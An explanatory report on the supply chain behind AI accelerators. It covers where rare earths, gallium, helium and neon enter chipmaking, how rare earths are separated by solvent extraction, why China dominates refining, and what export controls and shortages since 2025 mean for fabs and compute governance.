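# Rare earths, helium and process gases: supply chokepoints behind AI chips and their bearing on chip governance

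## Where refined metals and gases enter the making of an AI chip

Companies train and run large AI models on AI accelerators, chip packages such as Nvidia's GPUs that do many calculations at once. Making an accelerator takes many refined metals, gases and chemicals, and one or two countries produce most of the world's supply of several of them. China refines nearly all gallium and most rare earths, a group of seventeen metals that are hard to separate because they are so alike chemically. Helium comes mainly from gas plants in the United States and Qatar. Some governments and researchers hope to steer AI development by monitoring or restricting the chips it runs on, an approach called compute governance. A country that can cut off the materials also has leverage over the supply of those chips.

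Roussilhe, Pirson and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Purer than pure* that the semiconductor industry now uses more than 85% of the non-radioactive elements in the periodic table. Ordinary industrial grades are 95% to 99% pure, but chipmakers generally want 99.999% or better, because the smaller the features on a chip, the more damage one stray atom can do.

Purity requirements can make even a common element scarce. Only about 1% of the quartz mined in 2019 went into electronics, yet Roussilhe and colleagues count just 35 factories in the world that can make single-crystal silicon wafers, and two Japanese companies hold more than half of that market. For neon and copper, the industrial grade is nearly as pure as the chip grade, so any concentration in their supply must have other causes.

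### From blank wafer to data centre

Chipmaking starts with the wafer, a thin polished disc of silicon. Refiners heat quartz with carbon to get silicon metal, purify it to 99.9999999% (nine nines), and grow it into a single crystal with a purity of at least eleven nines. They then slice the crystal into wafers.

A fab is a factory that makes chips on these wafers, one patterned layer on top of another. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the patterns, and ASML's *How microchips are made* gives a modern chip up to 100 layers and the whole process up to four months. Each layer goes through roughly the same cycle, which Li (2023), in *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, sets out:

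1. Deposition. A machine lays a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on the wafer, often out of a gas.
2. Coating. The wafer gets a layer of resist, a chemical that changes when light hits it.
3. Lithography. Light shines through a patterned plate and prints the circuit pattern on the resist.
4. Etching. Gases or liquid baths cut the printed pattern into the film underneath.
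5. Implantation. On some layers, a beam of charged atoms changes how well parts of the silicon conduct.

Between these steps the fab cleans the wafer and polishes it flat with slurry, a liquid full of fine abrasive grains. It then fills many of the etched features with metal. Tungsten and copper connect the transistors to power, according to Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine*.

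Chipmakers use two main kinds of lithography machine. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest layers with 13.5-nanometre light, and deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines print most of the rest with longer wavelengths. The more advanced DUV machines use lasers that run on argon and fluorine, mixed with a larger amount of neon. An accelerator therefore depends on DUV laser gas even though EUV machines print its smallest features.

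The number of steps in making a chip depends on what counts as a step. ASML puts it in the hundreds. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) cites an OECD figure of more than a thousand. It also cites the OECD for as many as 500 specialised chemicals in some chips.

An accelerator needs fast memory as well as a processor, because the two exchange data constantly and ordinary memory chips elsewhere on the board are too slow. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor to speed up that exchange. According to SK hynix, the South Korean memory company, makers link the layers by creating thousands of microscopic holes in each chip and running electrodes through them. SK hynix fills the holes with copper, then adds metal wiring, thins the wafer, works on its back side, and cuts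 and tests it, according to ServeTheHome, a hardware news site. The company is now mass-producing a twelve-layer version for Nvidia's Vera Rubin accelerator, Financial News (2026) reported. Each of the twelve memory chips has to go through a fab, and linking them takes extra etching and metal, so HBM uses a lot of process material for each accelerator sold.

Packaging then joins the processor and the memory stacks on a shared base with very fine wiring. Contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards, build the boards into servers, and ship racks of servers to data centres.

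Gallium and germanium, two more materials with concentrated supply, enter at this last stage in the optical links between machines. Many of the lasers in these links are based on gallium compounds, and the glass fibre contains germanium. Marciniak points out that a shortage of optical modules can delay a data centre even after the GPUs have arrived.

### What stays in the chip, what the fab uses up, what sits in the machines

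How quickly a shortage affects production depends on where in this process the material goes. Silicon, copper and tungsten stay in the finished chip. The fab uses up etching gases, laser gas, helium and slurry, and little or none of them ends up in the chip. Other materials are part of the machines: rare-earth magnets in the motors that position the wafer, yttrium oxide coatings on the walls of etching chambers, and the ultra-pure silicon on EUV mirrors.

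Gas shortages are the first to disrupt production. A fab that runs out of etching gas can't etch, however many wafers and machines it has. Because a wafer spends months in production, it will still need gas well after a small stock has run out, so a supply cut threatens half-finished wafers as well as new orders.

Recovery from a supply cut can take longer than the cut itself. Early in the 2026 helium shortage, the consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that after about two weeks without Qatari supply, gas distributors might have to move their cryogenic equipment and revalidate their suppliers. That could take months regardless of when production restarted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*.

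Unlike materials that a fab uses up continuously, the magnets inside a lithography machine keep working after magnet exports stop. A cutoff first affects the toolmaker, which cannot finish new machines. It then affects fabs that planned to expand, and it affects existing fabs only when they run out of spare parts. Chamber coatings fall between these two cases, because plasma wears them away and the fab has to replace or recoat the parts on a schedule.

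If the supply of a metal that ends up in the chip is cut off, how long users can keep going depends largely on how much they have chosen to stockpile. US users consumed about 19,000 kilograms of gallium in 2025, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele 2026), a chapter of the US Geological Survey's yearly mineral summaries. That amount would fill a little over three cubic metres and cost about $11 million at the average import price, so a year's supply would be cheap and easy to hold. At the end of 2025, users held 3,400 kilograms, enough for about nine weeks.

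### Four tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that has so few suppliers and is so hard to replace that losing it stops whatever depends on it. Whether a material is a chokepoint depends on how few suppliers there are, whether a substitute exists, how long stocks last, and how long new capacity takes to build.

Others use similar lists. Marciniak names market share, switching costs, qualification periods, inventories and construction time. The International Energy Agency (IEA) ranks materials by supply risk, alternative supply routes and strategic importance. Strategic importance differs from the other criteria because it measures how much losing a material would matter rather than how likely or lasting the loss would be.

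Suppliers have to be counted at the right stage of production. China mines around 60% of the world's magnet rare earths, but it refines more than 90% of them and makes almost 95% of permanent magnets, according to the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*. Its higher share of refining reflects solvent extraction, the long chemical process that separates one rare earth from another. Countries often matter more than firms because one export-licensing authority can block exports from every refiner under it by ceasing to issue licences. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, therefore rates minerals by country on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration on which gallium scores 9,804 out of a maximum of 10,000.

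**Substitutes.** Nothing replaces helium for cooling below −429°F (about −256°C), but other rare gases can replace it where it is used only to keep air out (Goodin, 2026, *Helium and Rare Gases*). Most of a fab's helium isn't used in exactly either of these ways, and according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*, an industry newsletter, there are no good substitutes. Direct substitution for yttrium is generally not possible in electronics (Johnston, 2026, *Yttrium*). Light rare earths can replace heavy ones, the scarcer group that includes dysprosium and terbium, in several applications, though substitutes are generally less effective (Johnston, 2026, *Rare Earths (Heavy)*). Even a good substitute takes time to adopt, because a fab has to test any new material on its own production line before using it to make wafers for sale.

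**Stocks.** Numbers for stocks are the weakest of the four, because companies rarely publish them and have reason to sound calm in a crisis. Estimates of helium stocks in 2026 ran from six weeks to six months:

- The consultant Richard Brook put chipmakers' storage at about six weeks of supply, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat to chipmaking*.
- TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, had more than two months of helium and other materials, according to press reports that the research firm TrendForce collected.
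- Suppliers credited Samsung and SK hynix with four to six months, Firstpost reported.

The figures may differ partly because they count different things, such as tanks on site or gas a supplier has promised. Recycling also makes a stock last longer. According to TechInsights, TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses.

Gallium and helium are both by-products, gallium mostly of alumina and helium of natural gas, so a higher price alone does little to increase the supply of either. Idle plants could add some gallium. By Schnebele's figures, gallium capacity outside China is about 120,000 kilograms a year, six times what the United States uses, but output is only 9,000. Most of that capacity is in countries where production stopped years ago, so the plants would have to be restarted first. The IEA also finds that only one or two specialised suppliers outside the dominant country make equipment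 for ultra-high-purity gallium refining, and that refining projects outside that country cost from 20% to over 150% more to build.

The table below covers the main materials, with shares for 2025. The rare-earth figure comes from the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), which reports that the top refiner's share fell from over 90% in 2023 as the United States and Malaysia refined more. Another IEA text still gives the share as over 90%. The other entries come from the US Geological Survey. For germanium, Tolcin's *Germanium* (2026) calls China the leading producer but warns that world data are too limited to verify.

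| Material | Main role in chipmaking | Leading source and share | How long stocks last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths (refined) | Magnets in tool motors; some polishing slurries | China, 85% | No reliable figure |
| Yttrium | Coatings inside etching chambers | China, most of world supply | No reliable figure |
| Gallium | Power chips and lasers used around the processor | China, 99% | About nine weeks (US users) |
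| Germanium | Optical fibre; germane gas for deposition | China, share uncertain | No reliable figure |
| Helium | Cooling wafers, carrying other gases, finding leaks | United States, 43%; Qatar, 33% | Six weeks to six months |
| Neon | Most of the gas in DUV lasers | No country breakdown; United States about 14% | Three to six months |

The neon stock figure is a rough guide. It comes from a single remark by the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond, which told reporters that safety stocks of critical gases and materials usually last one to two quarters.

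The tests can give different results for the same material. Gallium has by far the most concentrated supply in the table, but a buyer could store years' worth of it in one room. Helium has two large sources rather than one, including the United States, but a fab uses it continuously and holds months' worth at most. Helium ran short in 2026, even though a ranking by market share alone would put it near the bottom.

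### Why the stakes are higher for AI hardware

AI accelerators are made in very few places. Akimitsu puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic, the most advanced processors, at 92%. That figure comes from a 2021 study and probably overstates Taiwan's share now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. According to more recent figures, TSMC does about 90% of the advanced packaging that accelerators need, and all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from three firms, SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

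Taiwan and South Korea import nearly all the materials in the table, but their sources differ. South Korea got 64.7% of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Korean press reports cited by TrendForce. Taiwan got about 30% each from Qatar and the United States, according to Firstpost. Johnston estimates that Japan and South Korea were the two largest destinations for China's yttrium exports in 2025.

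AI chips may suffer less than others in a shortage because they earn more per wafer. A chipmaker short of gas would likely make them first and cut back on cheaper products, as the Bloomberg Economics analyst Michael Deng suggested during the helium shortage. But a chipmaker can only allocate its own supply. Even if TSMC had enough helium, a shortage at a South Korean memory plant could still hold up Nvidia's accelerators, which cannot ship without HBM.

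## How rare earths are refined, and why China does most of it

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but they occur mixed together in the same minerals, and most buyers want only one or two of them. A magnet maker wants neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep the magnet strong when hot, while a company that coats etching chambers wants yttrium. Refining separates the mixture into pure products. China does most of this work, including for ore mined in other countries.

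### From rock to metal

Most rare earths come from hard-rock mines. Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, the world's largest, and Mountain Pass in California both produce bastnaesite, a mineral rich in light rare earths such as cerium, lanthanum and neodymium. Mount Weld in Australia produces monazite, which also contains radioactive thorium and some uranium. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* describes the route from ore to metal, which runs roughly like this:

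1. Concentration. The mine crushes and mills the ore, then uses froth, gravity or magnets to separate the rare-earth minerals from waste rock.
2. Cracking. The plant heats the concentrate with strong acid or with caustic soda, an alkali, because the minerals barely dissolve in their natural form.
3. Leaching. Water or dilute acid dissolves the rare earths out of the cracked solids.
4. Purification. The plant removes thorium, uranium, iron and aluminium. It can then turn the rare earths into a mixed carbonate or oxalate.
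5. Separation. Solvent extraction splits the mixture into individual rare earths, still in solution.
6. Precipitation. Oxalic acid or ammonium bicarbonate turns each rare earth into an insoluble salt, and a furnace turns the salt into an oxide.
7. Reduction. An electric current through molten salt, or a reaction with calcium or lanthanum, turns the oxide into metal.

Polishing powders, optical glass and yttrium coatings use the oxide, but magnet makers need the metal. They melt it into an alloy, mill the alloy to powder, press the powder into shape and bake it (sintering), then coat and magnetise the result.

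The mixed carbonate or oxalate is stable enough to ship long distances, so mining and separation can happen in different countries. A country can therefore have a large mine and still depend on foreign refineries for all of its usable rare earths.

### Heavy rare earths from clay, and Myanmar's part

Hard rock contains very little of the heavy rare earths. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) reproduces figures that put cerium at about 49% of the rare earths in average bastnaesite ore and dysprosium at about 0.03%. Most dysprosium and terbium comes instead from ionic clays, which form when granite weathers and its rare earths cling loosely to the surface of the clay.

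Because the clay holds the rare earths so loosely, miners can skip the crushing and cracking. They inject a salt solution, usually ammonium sulphate, into the hillside. The salt displaces the rare earths, which the miners pump out and precipitate. The method is cheap, but it can contaminate streams and groundwater with ammonium, sulphate and heavy metals.

Miners in southern China have worked such clays for decades. The deposits there have dwindled, and Beijing has closed most of the mines because of pollution and illegal digging, according to Sanderson. Much of the mining now takes place across the border in Kachin State, northern Myanmar. The IEA estimates that Myanmar mined over 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, though much of the industry is informal and the true figure is uncertain. The material goes to China for refining.

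This leaves China dependent on rare earths from a war zone in Myanmar. In late October 2024 the Kachin Independence Army, a rebel force, seized key mining areas from a militia allied with Myanmar's junta and put a 20% levy on exports. China closed border gates in response. Shipments to China fell to just over 300 tonnes in March 2025, 89% less than a year earlier, then recovered in April as the two sides talked. Sanderson calls this reliance a fundamental weakness, and suggests that China's April 2025 export controls on heavy rare earths served partly to keep scarce material in China.

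The weakness is limited, though, because almost nobody outside China could refine what the rebels mine. Although the rebels hold the mines, they had little choice but to come to terms with their one large customer.

### Solvent extraction

In solution, nearly all rare earths carry the same electric charge, and neighbours in the series differ only slightly in size. Solvent extraction separates them by exploiting that small difference many times over.

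The plant stirs acidic water containing dissolved rare earths together with a solvent, such as kerosene, that does not mix with water. The solvent contains an extractant, a compound that binds metals. Some of each rare earth crosses into the solvent. The usual extractants bind heavier rare earths slightly more tightly, so a slightly larger share of the heavier elements crosses. Each metal ion that crosses releases hydrogen ions into the water, so operators can control the exchange by adjusting the acidity. Metals move into the solvent when the water is weakly acidic and return to the water when it is strongly acidic.

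Lake, Siegrist and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Rare Earth Element Recovery*, define the two numbers that matter. A metal's distribution ratio, D, is its concentration in the solvent divided by its concentration in the water. The separation factor for metals A and B is the ratio of their distribution ratios:

β = D(A) / D(B)

If the separation factor is 1, the method does not separate the two elements. Suppose the factor is 2, with D(A) = 2 and D(B) = 1, and the plant stirs equal volumes of the two liquids. Two-thirds of A and half of B move into the solvent. If the plant started with equal amounts of each, the solvent now holds a mixture that is 57% A, which is too impure to sell to magnet makers.

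So the plant repeats the step in a row of dozens of mixer-settlers. Each has a tank where a stirrer blends the liquids, joined to a calmer tank where the kerosene floats back to the top. The kerosene flows along the row in one direction and the water in the other. In the extraction section, the kerosene picks up metal. In the scrubbing section, an acid wash returns the less tightly bound element to the water. In the stripping section, stronger acid removes the remaining metal from the kerosene, and the kerosene returns to the start.

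A short calculation gives the least number of stages. Take an equal mix of two neighbours and aim for 99.9% purity on both sides. At one end of the row there must be 999 parts of A for each part of B, and at the other end 999 parts of B for each part of A. Along the row, then, the ratio of A to B has to change by a factor of 999 × 999, or about a million. Each ideal stage multiplies the ratio by β, so the number of stages N must satisfy:

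N ≥ ln(999 × 999) / ln β ≈ 13.8 / ln β

At a separation factor of 2, this comes to about 20 stages, because doubling a number 20 times multiplies it by about a million. At a factor of 1.5, it comes to about 34.

Real circuits need more stages than this minimum, because the formula assumes that the plant recycles all its liquid and never takes any product out. *Simulation of Solvent Extraction Circuits for the Separation of Rare Earth Elements* (Turgeon, Boulanger and Bazin, 2023) reports a separation factor of about 1.5 between praseodymium and cerium. Its simulated circuit for that separation has 70 mixer-settlers for extraction and scrubbing, about twice the minimum, and four more for stripping. The comparison is rough because the circuit handles four elements at once.

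Their complete plant has ten circuits and 536 mixer-settlers, and it makes about 9.5 tonnes of oxides a day. That number of mixer-settlers is normal for the industry. *A critical review on solvent extraction of rare earths from aqueous solutions* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) also puts the upper range at hundreds of stages. The plant would need even more if it separated neodymium from praseodymium. Refiners usually leave those two together because separating them is expensive and magnets can be made from the mixture.

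### Why the process favours whoever already runs it

The theory is simple, but a plant designer also needs accurate numbers to apply it. Turgeon and colleagues list five published measurements of the separation factor between neodymium and praseodymium, ranging from 1.17 to 3.2. By the formula above, 99.9% purity would require at least 88 stages at the lowest value and at least 12 at the highest. That range is too wide to order equipment from, so a newcomer has to test its own ore with its own chemicals, first in the laboratory and then in a pilot plant.

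Refiners must control acidity just as carefully. Turgeon and colleagues simulated nine runs separating lanthanum and cerium from praseodymium and neodymium, varying the number of tanks and the acidity. With the scrubbing acid at pH 0, the praseodymium-neodymium product was never more than 47% pure, even with three times as many tanks. Stronger acid, at pH −0.5, raised the purity to at least 99.9%, but too much praseodymium and neodymium ended up in the lanthanum and cerium.

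Companies that have run plants for decades know which settings work and rarely publish them. Designers have traditionally relied on proprietary algorithms, according to Larochelle and Kasaini's *Predictive Modeling of Rare Earth Element Separation by Solvent Extraction Using Metsim* (2016). Turgeon and colleagues found little public information on industrial practice and very few experts for hire.

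Mistakes also take time to show. In a praseodymium-neodymium line, a change in flow takes several hours or more to affect the final product, according to *Multi-Delay Identification of Rare Earth Extraction Process Based on Improved Time-Correlation Analysis*. In a full plant, each circuit feeds the next, so an error in one spreads to those after it. Starting a new plant takes far longer than correcting a running one, because hundreds of tanks have to fill with metal and settle into balance. The owner pays for that metal and the chemicals well before making a sale.

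A simulated rare earth refinery uses about 44 tonnes of hydrochloric acid solution and 17 tonnes of caustic soda solution for every tonne of oxide it produces. Refineries therefore do best near a large chemical industry that sells cheaply, which China has. In 2026 the war in the Middle East cut sulphur supplies, and in May China curbed exports of sulphuric acid, which refiners of many minerals need. According to the IEA, sulphuric acid then became the largest cost for some mineral producers, ahead of energy.

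Most of those chemicals leave the plant as wastewater, and ores containing thorium also leave radioactive residue that someone has to store long after the mine closes. Some countries have no domestic disposal site for it, including Brazil, which classes the residue as radioactive waste and can currently dispose of it only by exporting it.

Refining margins are thin partly because a refinery has to process all the rare earths in its feed, including those in little demand. In the plant that Turgeon and colleagues simulated, lanthanum and cerium make up 58% of the output by weight but bring in less than 2% of the revenue at 2021 prices. Dysprosium and terbium are about 2% of the weight and 29% of the revenue. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, lanthanum oxide sold for about $1 a kilogram in 2025, too little for most producers outside China to recover the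 cost of separating it.

A new refinery's income therefore depends on a few metals whose prices are largely determined by Chinese output. The market is worth only about $6.4 billion a year, so even a few new plants could oversupply it. The IEA also finds that mineral refining projects outside the dominant country cost about 50% more to operate on average.

Tax rules widen the gap for magnets. Chinese prices for rare earths include 13% value-added tax. A Chinese magnet maker can reclaim this tax when it exports the magnet, but a foreign magnet maker buying the same rare earths from China cannot. Rare earths are around 40% of a magnet's cost, so the refund is worth roughly 5% of that cost.

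### China's share at each stage

China's share rises along the supply chain from mine to magnet, as the table below shows. The magnet rare earths in the table are neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium.

*China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, uses the same IEA outlook but puts China's share of refining in 2025 at 84% rather than 85%. Neither figure describes heavy rare earths well, because most of the tonnage is neodymium and praseodymium, which are light rare earths. *The Consequences of China's New Rare Earths Export Restrictions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts China's share of heavy rare earth processing at 99% until 2023. Almost all the rest came from one refinery in Vietnam, which then shut over a tax dispute. Companies outside China have only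 begun to separate heavy rare earths commercially since 2025.

| Stage | China's share | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining, all rare earths | About 69% | 2025 | US Geological Survey, in Sanderson |
| Mining, magnet rare earths | 60% | 2024 | IEA |
| Mining, dysprosium and terbium | 83% together with Myanmar | 2024 | IEA |
| Refining, magnet rare earths | 91%, then 85% | 2024, 2025 | IEA |
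| Processing, heavy rare earths | 99% | Until 2023 | CSIS |
| Sintered magnets | About 50%, then 94% | 2005, 2024 | IEA |

### How China built this position

The United States led the rare earth industry before China did. Molycorp, an American mining company, began producing rare earths at Mountain Pass in the early 1950s, and output grew in the 1960s when colour televisions needed europium to produce red. China overtook the United States in 1992 according to Lake and colleagues, or in the mid-1990s according to CSIS's *Developing Rare Earth Processing Hubs*.

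By then China had both ore and chemists. Xu Guangxian had developed a method for designing countercurrent extraction lines that engineers still use, and in 1987 he co-wrote a textbook on rare-earth solvent extraction. During the 1990s the government began treating rare earths as strategic minerals and restricted foreign participation in the industry. Meanwhile, American mines began shipping their material to China, where processing cost less, partly because environmental rules were looser.

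In 2006 the Chinese government began to set mining quotas, first for clays rich in heavy rare earths and then for all rare earths. From 2012 it limited separation as well as mining. Its aims included conserving ore and stopping illegal mines, but the quotas also gave it direct control over how much reached the market.

China also restricted exports. In 2010 it tightened quotas and licences, which helped push prices up as much as tenfold for a time. The World Trade Organization later ruled against the restrictions, and China removed them. By then, high prices had drawn in two competitors. Molycorp resumed production but later went bankrupt. Lynas, an Australian company that mines at Mount Weld and refines in Malaysia, survived.

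Magnet making moved to China over the same years. Japan made nearly half the world's sintered magnets in 2005 and about 5% in 2024. Chinese import duties made it hard to sell processed rare earths into China, and the tax refund rewarded companies that made magnets there. Sanderson says some foreign magnet makers set up in China in the 2010s as a result. Each one gave Chinese refineries another nearby customer and left refineries elsewhere with fewer.

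The state also merged the producers. Six state-backed groups dominated the industry after 2016, and in 2021 three of them combined into China Rare Earth Group. Since 2024 only that company and China Northern Rare Earth have received quotas. In 2025 the government extended the quotas to imported ore, including Myanmar's, and stopped publishing the totals.

Beijing can move world prices through two companies and one quota, without changing export licences. The mining quota rose from 255,000 tonnes in 2023 to 270,000 in 2024. Sanderson says the increases in those years helped to hold prices down and put financial pressure on projects abroad. They do not prove that China intended to undercut those projects, since its own carmakers and magnet makers also wanted more material, and prices have risen again since 2025. But an investor planning a refinery in Texas or Estonia faces the risk of low prices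 whatever the motive.

### Knowledge, cost or regulation

Analysts disagree about which obstacle does most to keep competitors out. CSIS stresses knowledge. It credits China with an absolute advantage in solvent extraction and says Western companies have struggled to run the process and control its pollution. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Rare Earth Processing Tear Sheet* (2024) rates the need for technical expertise as only a mild risk for American refineries, but rates scarce feedstock and competition for labour as major risks. The two views overlap, however, because the tear sheet attributes the labour problem partly to the need for specialised skills.

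For light rare earths, the evidence suggests that cost, more than know-how, explains China's dominance of refining. Plants in Malaysia, France and Estonia already separate rare earths on an industrial scale, so the knowledge exists outside China. China's share of refining also began to fall once governments elsewhere put up money. A country willing to pay more for neodymium can probably get it.

Operating costs alone don't explain why so little new supply of heavy rare earths has appeared outside China. In 2026 dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, according to the IEA, a gap that would cover a 50% higher operating cost many times over. The shortage of new supply is partly due to the years it takes to build a plant, and partly to fear that Beijing could issue more export licences and close the price gap before the plant opens. Skill also seems to matter,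 since almost no heavy separation took place outside China before 2025, and China restricts exports of its refining technology, which would achieve little if competitors already had it.

Looser regulation helped draw rare earth processing to China, but it explains less of China's dominance today. Beijing has since closed most of the country's clay mines, and much of the dirtiest work now takes place in Myanmar. Western rules on radioactive waste still add cost and delay for monazite, but they explain much less of China's lead in magnets, where the materials are already pure and the main difficulty is manufacturing. Only one supplier outside China makes equipment for grain boundary diffusion, a technique that makes magnets more heat-resistant, and its machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

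## What a rare-earth shortage does to chipmaking

Chipmakers use rare earths in small amounts for several unrelated jobs. Yttrium protects the inside of etching machines, cerium polishes wafers, and neodymium magnets, often with some dysprosium or terbium, drive the motors that move wafers around. A shortage of yttrium or cerium could cut output from machines that are already running, while a shortage of magnets mostly delays new machines.

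In April 2025 China began to require export licences for seven rare earths: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Cerium is not on the list. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten global chipmaking supply chains*, the rules also apply to finished goods containing the listed metals, so they cover neodymium magnets that contain dysprosium.

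### Yttrium in etching chambers

An etching machine cuts patterns into a wafer with plasma, a gas so energetic that many of its atoms have lost electrons. The plasma also wears away parts of the chamber that holds the wafer. *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, explains that the worn parts shed small particles, which can spoil a chip if they land on the wafer. Toolmakers therefore coat many of the parts with yttrium oxide or a related compound. Yttrium oxide wears away more slowly in fluorine plasma than quartz or aluminium oxide does.

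If the supply of coated parts stops, a chamber can keep running while its existing parts wear. Defects rise, and eventually the fab has to take the machine out of use. How long this takes varies a lot between machines, depending on the gases, the power of the plasma and how many defects the fab will accept. In the meantime, the fab can clean the chamber more often, run parts past their usual limit, or go back to aluminium oxide, but each of these reduces the number of good chips per machine.

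Richard Thurston, chief executive of Great Lakes Semiconductor, told Jackson, Lampert and colleagues at Reuters in November 2025 that a yttrium shortage would lengthen production times, raise costs and make equipment less efficient, but that immediate shutdowns were unlikely. An unnamed industry source was more worried and rated the shortage nine out of ten for severity.

AI accelerators are exposed to this because both their processors and their high-bandwidth memory (HBM) need so much etching.

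The danger for a fab is that its parts supplier can't find any yttrium to buy. Price alone is unlikely to keep yttrium out of a fab. A coating 0.15 millimetres thick that covers one square metre contains 0.75 kilograms of yttrium oxide, at about 5 grams per cubic centimetre. In November 2026 the pricing agency Argus put yttrium oxide at about $1.15 million a tonne in Europe and $9,144 in China, according to Kern (2026), in *Yttrium's 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*. The oxide in the coating would cost about $860 in Europe and $7 in China. Spraying wastes some of the powder, but even several times $860 is small next to the cost of an etching machine, which runs to millions of dollars.

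### Cerium for polishing

Cerium oxide slurry removes silicon dioxide quickly and slows sharply when it reaches the silicon nitride underneath. Fabs use it to level the oxide-filled trenches that separate neighbouring transistors, a step in making both processors and memory. This step would stop once slurry stocks ran out. Silica slurries can do some of the same work, but they are generally less selective.

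Cerium itself is in surplus, though. China's cerium oxide exports rose 67% in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, at about $2,200 a tonne, according to SMM's *China Rare Earth Export Review*. Those exports serve the car industry and polishing of all kinds, so they are weak evidence that finished chip-grade slurry, a specialised product, is also plentiful.

Some advanced processes also put a very thin layer containing lanthanum in the transistor gate to adjust the voltage at which the transistor switches on. The amounts are tiny, and lanthanum is in surplus too.

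### Magnets and the delay to new machines

A lithography machine has to move a wafer quickly and then position it to within a few nanometres. It does this with motors in which electric coils push against rows of strong magnets. Vacuum pumps and the robots that carry wafers between chambers also use magnets. Motors that run cool can use magnets with less dysprosium and terbium, which protect magnets from heat.

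A magnet shortage would hold up replacement pumps and robots as well as new machines. A toolmaker can redesign a motor to use magnets with less dysprosium, but the new motor may be larger or slower, and the toolmaker may have to test the machine again. Samarium-cobalt magnets tolerate heat well, but samarium is also on China's April 2025 export-control list.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, including a rule that foreign firms needed its approval to re-export products containing Chinese rare earths. In the best-known warning about chipmaking tools, an unnamed person familiar with ASML told Bloomberg that the rules might delay the company's shipments by weeks, according to The Japan Times (2025). The person pointed to the re-export rule in particular, so at least part of the expected delay came from waiting for approval, which could have held up shipments even if ASML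 had enough magnets.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, sounded calmer in public that month. Reuters' *ASML CFO says decline in China sales not linked with previous stockpiling* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We have inventory, we have alternatives," though he was less comfortable about limits lasting through the next three years. He told Bloomberg that the company had materials for "the next couple of months", according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML is prepared for China's rare-earth export controls*. China suspended the October rules in November, before it was clear whether the delays would happen.

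### Lasers, phone filters and hard drives

Many lasers in inspection tools use crystals or fibres containing neodymium or ytterbium. Changing the element usually changes the wavelength, so a toolmaker can't easily swap one for another. But each laser needs very little, and a shortage would mainly delay new tools. In lithography, DUV lasers use gas instead, and the main laser used to produce EUV light uses carbon dioxide.

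Data centres depend on erbium, which amplifies light in long fibre links. Between early June and 6 August 2026, its price rose 50% in Europe and more than 40% in China as buyers stocked up in case Beijing tightened its controls, according to TrendForce's *China Rare-Earth Curbs Send Japan Dysprosium Imports Down 82% in 1H26* (2026). A cutoff would slow construction of new long-distance links but have much less effect on the short links between accelerators in one building, which usually don't need amplifiers.

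Reports on chip shortages give scandium more attention than its role in AI justifies. Manufacturers use ions to knock atoms off a scandium-aluminium target (sputtering), and the atoms settle on a wafer as a film of scandium aluminium nitride. The film goes into radio-frequency filters, which let a phone pick out one band of signals. Each wafer needs only a few grams of scandium, according to Tom's Hardware.

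In February 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters (2026) that scandium shortages were putting production of next-generation 5G chips at risk. Patel said all the major US chipmakers use scandium in filters that go into nearly every 5G phone and base station, and that stocks would probably last months rather than years. The world produces only a few tens of tonnes of scandium a year. The shortage is a serious problem for makers of phone parts, but AI accelerators don't need these filters because they exchange data over wires and optical fibre. Reuters also mentions small uses of scandium in advanced chip processing and packaging, but doesn't link any of them to AI processors.

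Hard drives use neodymium magnets, with dysprosium added, to swing the arm that reads and writes data. Data centres keep a lot of training data on these drives. In a shortage, installed drives would keep working, and buyers who couldn't get new ones could use flash storage, which has no magnets but costs more for the same capacity.

| Use | What a shortage does | What could replace it | Effect on AI chips |
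|---|---|---|---|
| Yttrium chamber coatings | Parts wear out; more defects and downtime | Aluminium oxide, with faster wear | Gradual loss of current output |
| Cerium slurry | Polishing stops when stocks run out | Silica slurry for some steps | Severe in principle, but cerium is plentiful |
| Magnets in tools | New machines and spare parts arrive late | Magnets with less dysprosium; redesigned motors | Slower growth in output |
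| Laser crystals | New inspection tools arrive late | Few quick substitutes | Slower growth in output |
| Erbium in fibre amplifiers | New long-distance links arrive late | Other amplifier types on some links | None on chip output |
| Scandium in radio filters | Phone and base-station parts run short | Filters without scandium, with lower performance | Little or none |
| Magnets in hard drives | New drives arrive late | Flash storage | None on chip output |

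### Shortages since April 2025

Yttrium shipments to the United States collapsed after the April controls. China exported 17 tonnes of yttrium products there in the following eight months, down from 333 tonnes in the eight months before, according to Chinese customs data cited by Reuters and CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later*. The recovery has been erratic. CSIS reports 20 tonnes for February 2026, compared with 66 tonnes in January 2025. Shipments of yttrium oxide then reached about 60 tonnes in March, fell to zero in May and June, and partly resumed in July, according to 王. Some licensed Chinese suppliers still hesitated to ship because they feared a buyer might resell the material to a restricted user.

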